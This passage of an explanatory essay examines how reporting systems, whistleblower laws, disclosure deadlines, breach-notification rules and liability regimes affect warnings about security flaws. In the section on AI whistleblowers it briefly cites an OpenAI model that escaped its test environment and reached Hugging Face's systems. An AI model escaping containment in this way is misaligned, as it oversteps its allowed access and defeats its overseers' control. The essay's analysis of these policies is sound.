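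USENIX's *Musings* (2020) says the halt "didn't work" because users still had to install patches frequently, though it acknowledges that the rampage of worms (programs that spread by themselves) slowed. That standard is too strict, since software with fewer flaws can still need monthly patches. A fairer criticism is that Microsoft didn't keep prioritising security everywhere. When Andrew Harris warned about the sign-in weakness fourteen years after the memo, Microsoft's product managers chose to wait for a long-term replacement.

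### What pilots tell NASA

Gates could order a halt only once he knew about the problem. American aviation has a system for collecting warnings from people who might otherwise hide them.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, began receiving the reports instead.

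The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. At least two analysts read each one, and they may phone the sender with questions. NASA then removes the sender's name and other identifying details. It sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA or others who can fix them, and publishes a selection of reports in a database and a newsletter.

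The FAA gives people a reason to report their own mistakes. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will not fine them or suspend their licence for it, provided they had no violations in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it in another way. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or pilots who were unqualified to fly.

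NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. Its alerts have led to corrected charts, clearer airport markings and changes in procedures. The number of crashes they prevented is much harder to estimate. Fatal airline accidents became far rarer over the same decades, but aircraft and training also improved. After the TWA crash, for instance, the FAA ordered airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. The reporting system covered the whole country from the start, so there is no comparison group.

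### Why more reports can be good news

The twentyfold rise in reports doesn't mean that flying became twenty times more dangerous. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, found error counts similarly hard to interpret in a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected better-run teams to make fewer errors, but recorded error rates, which varied roughly tenfold across the units, were higher in those with better-rated managers and teamwork.

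A research assistant who didn't know the error rates then observed the units and interviewed their staff. His ranking of the units by how openly staff could discuss mistakes closely matched their ranking by recorded errors. The better units were probably reporting more of their errors rather than making more. The study covered only eight units, however, and Edmondson couldn't count errors that nobody detected. Her larger study of 51 teams at a manufacturer, published in 1999, found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from mistakes. That was also a correlation, so successful teams may have found it easier to be open.

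The same confusion could make a company abandon a good policy. Suppose the booking company has 200 serious flaws and its engineers report 20% of them, which is 40 warnings. A year after it promises not to punish anyone for reporting, it has 160 flaws and engineers report half, which is 80 warnings. A board that sees only the warnings will think security has become twice as bad. To tell whether there are more flaws or engineers are reporting a larger share of them, the board needs a measure that doesn't depend on reporting, such as the results of running the same security scan each year.

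### Reviews that blame nobody

Some software companies try to create this openness with blameless reviews. After a failure, the people involved write down what happened, what each of them knew at the time and why their actions seemed sensible. They then agree on repairs and assign each one to someone. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and Google's engineers recommended it in their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*.

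The case for these reviews rests mostly on such testimony. Surveys by DORA, a research group now at Google, link open workplace cultures with better software delivery, but the same respondents usually rate both the culture and the results. Neither the testimony nor the surveys show that companies with blameless reviews have fewer breaches. The reviews start after something has gone wrong, so they can help the engineer with the forgotten server only by showing her how managers treat people who admit mistakes.

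A promise never to blame anyone could backfire. In the engineer's calculation, her expected loss from staying silent would fall from 1.5 to zero, but a warning would still annoy her manager. The FAA avoids this by protecting people who report but not those who stay quiet. A company could do the same by forgiving engineers for missing a patch but not for concealing that they missed it.

### Someone outside the product team

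Another approach is to have security staff report to someone other than the executive whose product they might delay. The auditors in Keil's interviews thought this independence made it easier to speak up. Microsoft eventually required a review by security specialists before it released a product.

There is little evidence on results. Bob Bragdon reported in *CSO* magazine in 2014 that companies whose CISO answered to the chief information officer had 14% more downtime from security incidents than those whose CISO answered to the chief executive. The figure comes from a survey, and companies whose CISO answers to the chief executive probably take security more seriously in other ways, which could also explain the difference.

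Higgs and colleagues found in 2016 that American companies with a technology committee on the board were more likely to report a breach, mainly when the committee was new. Some companies may have created committees because they already had problems, and others may have become better at detecting breaches.

A separate reporting line can leave security staff without influence, as it did at Equifax, where the security chief couldn't order anyone to install a patch. It helps most if they can also delay a release, or at least make an executive sign off on going ahead.

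### Risk acceptances that run out

That signature can have an expiry date, like the review date that Sistany recommends. If it expires on 30 June, for example, the manager must repair the flaw or sign again. This gives a deadline, like Y2K's, to a flaw that has no natural one. It also prevents a new manager from inheriting an old risk without noticing.

No good study seems to have tested whether expiry dates reduce breaches, so the case for them rests on reasoning and practitioners' advice. The closest evidence concerns deadlines for repairs. In late 2021 CISA began setting dates by which federal agencies had to fix flaws that attackers were already using. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, found in 2024 that the agencies met those dates more often than organisations that weren't bound by them. Agencies differ from private companies in many ways, but the comparison does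 cover responses to the same flaws.

Expiry dates can easily become a formality. If the booking company accepts all 200 of its flaws for six months at a time, managers have to make 400 decisions a year, or about eight a week. They will soon renew the acceptances without reading them. The company would do better to use the procedure only for perhaps 20 dangerous flaws and send any second renewal to a more senior manager.

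### Ninety days, then everyone knows

Outside researchers can set a deadline that the software's supplier has no power to extend. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports the flaws it finds privately to the supplier. It normally publishes the details after 90 days, whether or not a patch exists, so the supplier's managers can't keep the warning secret by ignoring it.

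Project Zero reported in 2022 that suppliers had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it had reported under its 90-day disclosure deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. The report did not compare these with similar flaws that had no deadline, so suppliers may have become faster for other reasons.

Ashish Arora and colleagues provided better evidence in 2010. They used records from CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and from a public database to compare how quickly suppliers released patches before and after a flaw became public. At any given moment, a supplier that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Flaws weren't made public at random, so some of the difference may come from the flaws themselves. But the effect is large, and suppliers have an obvious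 incentive to fix flaws that the public knows about.

Publication also helps attackers when no patch is ready or customers are slow to install one. A deadline therefore puts some customers at risk to make suppliers release patches sooner for everyone. It wouldn't help with the loyalty server, whose supplier published a patch seven months ago. Outsiders can buy a copy of Windows and study it, but they usually can't inspect a company's private network without permission.

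### Could software copy aviation?

In 2017 Jonathan Bair, Steven Bellovin and colleagues proposed a system like NASA's for reporting near misses in computer security, such as an attack that only the last defence stopped. If an Equifax administrator had happened to find the unpatched portal before the attackers did, for example, a report could have let competitors learn from the scan that missed it.

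Pilots have an unusually strong reason to report hazards, because they will be on board if the next flight crashes. A manager who leaves a loyalty-programme server unpatched loses little if thieves steal customers' records. Airlines also share a regulator, the FAA, which controls the penalties and so can promise not to punish a pilot who reports a hazard. A software company may face the SEC, the FTC, state authorities and lawsuits from its own customers, and no single agency can offer immunity from all of them. Congress could offer it, as the Y2K law shows, but that law covered one flaw for less than three years.

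Airlines compete with each other, like booking companies, but a crash at one airline can frighten passengers away from all of them. A booking company may gain customers when a rival has a breach, so it has less reason to help the rival avoid one.

The hardest difference to remove between aviation and software security is that criminals can exploit security reports. If NASA publishes a report about a confusing approach to an airport, the approach doesn't become more dangerous. But a criminal could use a report about an unpatched server to find a target, and technical details might identify the company even if its name were removed. A central collection of such reports would itself be worth stealing. The organisation running it could withhold details until companies had fixed the problems, but other companies need the warning most during that delay.

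A single company can copy the pilots' bargain with fewer of these problems, because only its own staff read the reports. It could have someone outside the engineer's chain of command receive them, and promise not to punish anyone for a mistake they report within ten days of noticing it. The person who forgot to patch the loyalty server would then have a reason to say so. The report would still be a company document, though, so customers' lawyers could demand it after a breach.

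## Laws that reward or protect warnings and penalise neglect

A company can break its promise not to punish engineers for reporting problems. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that no law forbids, so an engineer who reports an unpatched server is safe from dismissal only if a statute covers that kind of report. A former WhatsApp manager's lawsuit shows how hard it can be to find such a statute.

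### Attaullah Baig's case against Meta

Attaullah Baig joined Meta's messaging service WhatsApp in 2021 and sued the company in September 2025, claiming it had fired him for his warnings. According to CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation*, Baig says that soon after he arrived, a test showed that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' personal data and could copy it without leaving a trace.

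*Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025) lists six failures that Baig says he described to WhatsApp's leaders in October 2022. He alleges that WhatsApp had no complete list of the data it collected or of the systems that stored it, the same gap that Equifax's staff had asked for money to fill. He also alleges that WhatsApp couldn't see who was looking at the data, had no round-the-clock team to detect breaches, and did too little about attackers who took over some 100,000 accounts a day. He says it had ten security engineers, when companies of its size usually had around 200.

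Baig says his supervisor told him to work on less important tasks and first criticised his performance three days after he first raised his concerns. The supervisor later called one of his reports "the worst doc I have seen in my life". Baig wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in January 2024, filed a complaint with the SEC that November, and told Zuckerberg about the complaint in December. Less than two months later, in February 2025, Meta told Baig it was dismissing him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025).

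Meta denies retaliating against Baig and says it dismissed him for poor performance. It also disputes that he was WhatsApp's head of security, describing him as a software engineering manager with several directors above him. His lawyer gave reporters emails in which Meta employees called him head of security.

The Labor Department agency that handles such complaints rejected Baig's. It found no reasonable link between his reports and his dismissal, largely because Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behaviour in between. Baig claims that those criticisms were themselves retaliation. To settle that, someone would have to judge whether his work had got worse, ideally by comparing it with that of colleagues who had not complained.

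Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be certain kinds of fraud or a violation of SEC rules. Baig therefore had to connect WhatsApp's security to Meta's obligations to its shareholders.

In March 2026 Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Baig's complaint against Meta didn't contain enough facts to show that he had reported violations of SEC rules, securities fraud or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* adds that his reports didn't relate to internal accounting controls. Many of his warnings concerned a privacy order that the FTC had imposed on Meta in 2020. Reporting a breach of that order,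 even a very serious one, doesn't by itself protect an employee under Sarbanes-Oxley.

The judge allowed Baig to rewrite his complaint, and he did. By late October Meta was asking her to dismiss the fourth version permanently, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. Meta argues that this version repeats theories the court has already rejected and doesn't show that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about any report the law protects. In March the judge ruled only on what Baig had written in his complaint, not on whether his warnings were accurate or why Meta dismissed him.

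Judge Engelmayer had also taken a narrow view of accounting controls when he dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. The ruling relieved CISOs who feared being sued over weak security, but the same view leaves employees who report weak security with less protection.

Sarbanes-Oxley also gives engineers a perverse incentive to word security warnings as accusations of fraud. An engineer who writes "this server needs a patch" may not be protected, but she might be if she writes "we are deceiving our shareholders about this server." The engineer at the hotel-booking company probably doesn't know what her company has told investors, and the accusation would annoy her manager much more than the request for a patch.

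### How much protection is worth

Laws against retaliation change what an engineer expects to lose by warning. After the OpenAI dismissals, a 5% chance of losing her job and good name raised that loss from 4.6 units to 9.6 in the engineer's private calculation. Suppose a new law lets half of the people dismissed in this way recover 80% of what they lost. It lowers her expected loss by

$$0.05 \times 0.5 \times 80 = 2,$$

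to 7.6. That is still far more than the 1.5 units she expects to lose by staying silent. Even a perfect law would only bring the figure back to 4.6, because no court can stop her manager from resenting the delay to his booking page.

Half is a generous guess, judging by the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, which law professor Richard Moberly examined in a 2007 study. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that the Labor Department decided at the initial stage and 6.5% of those that went to its judges. Many lost because the law didn't cover their employer or their report. These percentages don't measure the law's whole effect, because companies may settle the strongest cases and the law may have deterred some managers from retaliating.

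The EU protects a wider range of reports. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers breaches of EU law in several areas, including personal data and network security. EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data secure, so the booking company's engineer would probably be protected in Europe if she reported the problem with the loyalty server. If her employer then dismissed her, it would have to prove it had another reason.

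### Warnings about AI that report no crime

Employees of AI companies face a further difficulty because many of the dangers that worry them involve no illegal activity. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". The Institute for Law & AI quotes their argument that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity.

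California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. Transparency International U.S. (2025) notes that it protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks even when nobody has broken a specific law. But the threshold for such risks is high. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes it as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1bn in damage. The law also limits this protection to employees whose job involves assessing or managing such risks. It would probably not protect an engineer at an AI company, or most of her colleagues, for reporting an old server full of customer records.

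In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act has protected whistleblowers since August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. It extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to violations of the AI Act, so it is less useful to someone worried about a danger that the Act allows.

Several proposals are before Congress, but none has become law. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not the danger is illegal. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double back pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

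That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding almost the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Their amendment would cover contractors as well as employees. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed bill with a Senate committee's version, so the amendment was not law by then. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own protections. Transparency International U.S. fears that Congress will instead override state AI laws and remove California's protections.

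Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to go further, give the example of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen this and told a government body, it is unclear whether American law would have protected them. Grassley's bill would improve their position, but the phrase "substantial and specific" also leaves room for argument. If an engineer warns that one of 200 old flaws will probably cause a breach, without knowing which, the danger is substantial, but a company's lawyers could argue that it is not specific.

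### A share of the settlement

The False Claims Act pays insiders instead of limiting what they lose. This American law dates from 1863 and penalises anyone who knowingly makes false claims for government money. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and normally gets 15–25% of the proceeds if the government takes over the case, or 25–30% if it doesn't. The company can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

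Many federal contracts contain security requirements, so a contractor that misstates its security may be making a false claim. In 2021 the Justice Department began to pursue such cases more actively. The table lists the settlements and whistleblowers' shares that the department or the whistleblowers' lawyers announced.

| Organisation | Year | Alleged misstatement | Settlement | Insiders' share |
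|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | Compliance with Pentagon and NASA security rules | $9m | $2.61m |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | Its security score | $4.6m | $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | Security of a system used for defence work | $8.4m | $1.51m |
| Illumina | 2025 | Security of its gene-sequencing machines | $9.8m | $1.9m |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | Security of a university laboratory | $875,000 | $201,250 |

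None of these cases required a breach. The government alleged that Illumina had sold agencies machines with vulnerable software while overstating how well it protected them, and the Justice Department argued that this violated the Act whether or not anyone had attacked a machine. That makes the Act unusual, since most other consequences of neglect follow only after an attack. A settlement doesn't prove the allegation, however, because a company may pay to avoid a trial.

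There is reasonable evidence that financial rewards encourage insiders to report wrongdoing. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* reports that whistleblowers' tips led to the recovery of nearly $53bn, around 70% of the civil fraud money the US recovered between 1987 and 2023. However, some of those whistleblowers would have reported the fraud without a reward, and most of the money came from fraud unrelated to software security, especially in health care.

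In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and the Act often applies, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways that might make fraud easier for employees to notice, but a gap that large is hard to explain if rewards don't matter.

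The reward may be worth less than it looks to an engineer deciding whether to sue. Say that a case would settle for $5m, that her share would be 18% and that it has a one in ten chance of succeeding. Her expected reward is

$$0.1 \times 0.18 \times \$5\text{m} = \$90{,}000,$$

and a lawyer who takes 40% would leave her $54,000. If suing gives her an even chance of losing work worth $150,000, she expects to lose $75,000 and is better off keeping quiet. An engineer who has already left the company has much less to lose, and several of the insiders in these cases were former employees. Companies therefore have to worry about what people will report after they leave, which may be a better reason to treat warnings seriously than anything a current employee can threaten.

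The law pays insiders for proving that a company made a false claim, not for getting flaws repaired. An insider's lawsuit starts under seal and stays secret while the government investigates, often for years. James Glenn, who worked for a Danish partner of the equipment maker Cisco, told Cisco in 2008 that attackers could take control of its video surveillance software. He lost his job, and sued in 2011. Cisco warned customers about the problem in 2013 and settled for $8.6m in 2019, and Glenn received about $1.6m of that. He had warned the company before suing, but an insider who cared only about the money could let false claims accumulate, because a larger fraud means a larger reward. The main restraint is that another insider might sue first.

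The booking company's engineer can't use the Act, because her company didn't promise the government anything about its loyalty server. If the company were publicly traded, she could tell the SEC, which pays insiders 10–30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1m. She would then have the same difficulty as Baig in showing that leaving a server unpatched violated securities law. US federal law offers her no comparable reward for reporting the risk to the 400,000 customers' private data.

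### Letters to 400,000 customers

Breach-notification laws make a company tell people when someone has stolen their data. A breach then costs the company more, because it has to pay to send letters and loses customers who leave after reading them. California's law, the first in the United States, took effect in 2003, and all 50 states had one by 2018.

Because the states acted at different times, researchers can compare those that had a law with those that didn't yet. Suppose yearly reports of identity theft rose from 100 to 112 per 100,000 people in states that adopted a law in 2005, and from 100 to 118 in states that waited. The law's estimated effect is then six fewer reports per 100,000 people, or about 5%. This estimate is valid only if the first group would also have reached 118 without the law.

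Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used this design in 2011. They analysed identity-theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws had reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect.

The drop could be entirely due to customers protecting themselves. Someone who gets a letter can replace a bank card or block new loans in their name, but neither makes the company's servers safer. Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler later studied breaches directly in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* and found no decrease in their number or size after states passed these laws, nor any longer-term decrease in misuse of the stolen data.

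Breach counts, like Edmondson's counts of medication errors, are hard to interpret because they depend on reporting. A notification law makes companies reveal breaches they would once have kept secret, so reported breaches can rise while actual breaches fall. Greenwood and Vaaler's results on misuse are less affected by this problem, but victims who receive notification letters may be more likely to complain to the FTC.

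Comparing states with and without breach notification laws could also understate the laws' effect, because one state's law can benefit residents of another. In 2005, California law required the data broker ChoicePoint to tell about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. After a public outcry, it also told more than 100,000 people elsewhere, including residents of states without such a law.

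Aniket Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* suggests that the details of a state's law matter more than whether it has one. Kesari compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states that matched its earlier trends. Requiring companies to tell only customers had little effect. Requiring them to notify state regulators as well lowered reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that made companies report even low-risk breaches raised identity theft reports by about 4%. People who get a letter about every harmless incident may stop reading the letters, just as managers stop paying attention to trivial alarms. Testing many legal details will turn up some differences by chance, so the 4% increase in particular needs checking.

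None of this would persuade the booking company to fund the repair programme. If notification raised the cost of a breach from $4m to $5m, the programme would save the company $0.4m a year instead of $0.32m, but it would still cost $1m. The law also gives the company a small reason not to look for intruders, since it can't notify anyone about a breach it hasn't noticed.

### Making the company pay for other people's losses

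The company agreed to the repair programme once its own share of a $20m breach reached $12.5m. It already bears $4m, so a law would have to make it pay at least $8.5m, or about 53%, of the $16m that falls on outsiders. If only one customer in five claimed, the company would pay $3.2m of that $16m and would still refuse the programme.

Fines can make up some of the difference. In 2020 the British data protection regulator fined British Airways £20m over a breach that exposed the details of more than 400,000 people, after finding that the airline should have identified and fixed the weaknesses. A small booking company would probably pay much less, because the regulator must keep fines proportionate.

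The economic case for making software suppliers liable is that they can often prevent harm most cheaply. One supplier can remove a flaw before release, while 10,000 customers would each have to find it and install a patch. Customers usually give up most of their right to compensation when they accept a software licence. Anderson's British banks became careless under a similar arrangement. The US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed shifting more liability onto suppliers, but this needed Congress to act. The EU has gone much further with two laws.

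The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must assess the risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15m or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. According to Checkmarx, three-quarters of organisations knowingly release vulnerable software, so enforcing the rule on known flaws would change industry practice considerably.

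Only part of the Act applies so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The duties on design and repair start on 11 December 2027.

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. If a defect causes certain kinds of harm, the manufacturer must pay even if it was careful. A product can be defective because it lacks the security people are entitled to expect, or because its maker failed to supply a necessary update. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, victims will generally have to wait for the national law, because a directive doesn't by itself let one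 private party sue another.

The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal files, but not data theft on its own. If attackers copied the loyalty server's records, customers couldn't claim under the directive, though they might under EU data protection law. The Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't apply to the booking company either, since it uses the web software but doesn't sell it, and the supplier published a patch seven months ago. Both laws are aimed mainly at suppliers, but many predictable failures happen at the companies they supply.

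### Cost, volunteers and knowing too little

Suppliers object that liability will make software more expensive and drive small firms out of the market. The European Commission estimated that complying with the Cyber Resilience Act would cost up to about €29bn in total and save companies €180–290bn a year by preventing incidents. The savings estimate relies on an assumption about how many incidents the Act will prevent, which nobody can check before the main duties begin. The savings could be much smaller and still cover the cost, but the smallest firms will pay the most relative to their revenue.

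Open-source software was a bigger problem, because its developers often give it away and couldn't pay damages. An early draft of the Act alarmed them. The final versions of both laws exempt free software developed outside a business. A non-profit that supports widely used code, such as the PHP Foundation, may have lighter duties and faces no fines. The Act also requires a manufacturer that fixes a flaw in someone else's component to share the fix with whoever maintains it. PHP's maintainers could have benefited from such help during the two years when they couldn't agree on a fix.

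The objection most relevant to engineers is that liability may encourage silence. A company can meet a duty to remove known vulnerabilities by fixing them or by not finding out about them. The Act requires regular security tests to prevent deliberate ignorance, but a company can still test where it expects to find little.

The directive has an advantage over American negligence law, under which an engineer's blunt email is so damaging to her company because it can show carelessness. Under the directive, the company must pay for a defect even if it wasn't careless, whether or not an engineer had reported the defect in writing. Suppressing a warning therefore saves the company less than it would under negligence law, while acting on one saves just as much. The email could still help a victim prove that the defect existed, and courts can order companies to hand over relevant evidence, so lawyers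 may still advise engineers to phone rather than write, though they have less reason to.

In 2023 more than 50 security specialists signed an open letter objecting that the 24-hour reports would give governments details of unpatched flaws, which spies or criminals might steal. The final Act lets authorities delay sharing a report in some circumstances, but keeping so many reports together is still a risk.

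### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Lawsuits and fines depend on somebody finding out what went wrong, and companies have reasons to keep that to themselves. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the agency that investigates American air crashes. It began work in 2022 with members from government and private companies. It was meant to explain major incidents and recommend changes, not to punish anyone.

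In its third report, published in April 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board examined how Chinese hackers had broken into the email accounts of senior American officials in 2023 through Microsoft's cloud service. The board called the intrusion preventable, blamed a series of mistakes by Microsoft and said that the company's security culture needed an overhaul. The next month Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security ahead of other priorities, including new features. Microsoft also tied part of its top executives' pay to security. Engineers' warnings rarely affect executives' pay in this way, though the board was not solely responsible for the changes, since Microsoft had started a security programme before the report came out.

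The board was weaker than the body it was modelled on. It couldn't compel anyone to testify or produce documents, and its members had other jobs, some at companies that competed with those under investigation. Biden's order had told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but it studied a flaw in Log4j, a free software component, instead. It therefore never examined the sign-in weakness that Andrew Harris had reported inside Microsoft.

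Air-crash investigators also have a legal protection that the board lacked. American law bars the use of their reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages but leaves the facts available to both sides. The proposed privilege for breach investigations would work in a similar way, but the public would have to place more trust in a company's own lawyer than in an independent investigator.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members, along with those of the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The board was only a few months into its investigation of how Chinese hackers had got into several American telephone companies, and had published no findings from it.
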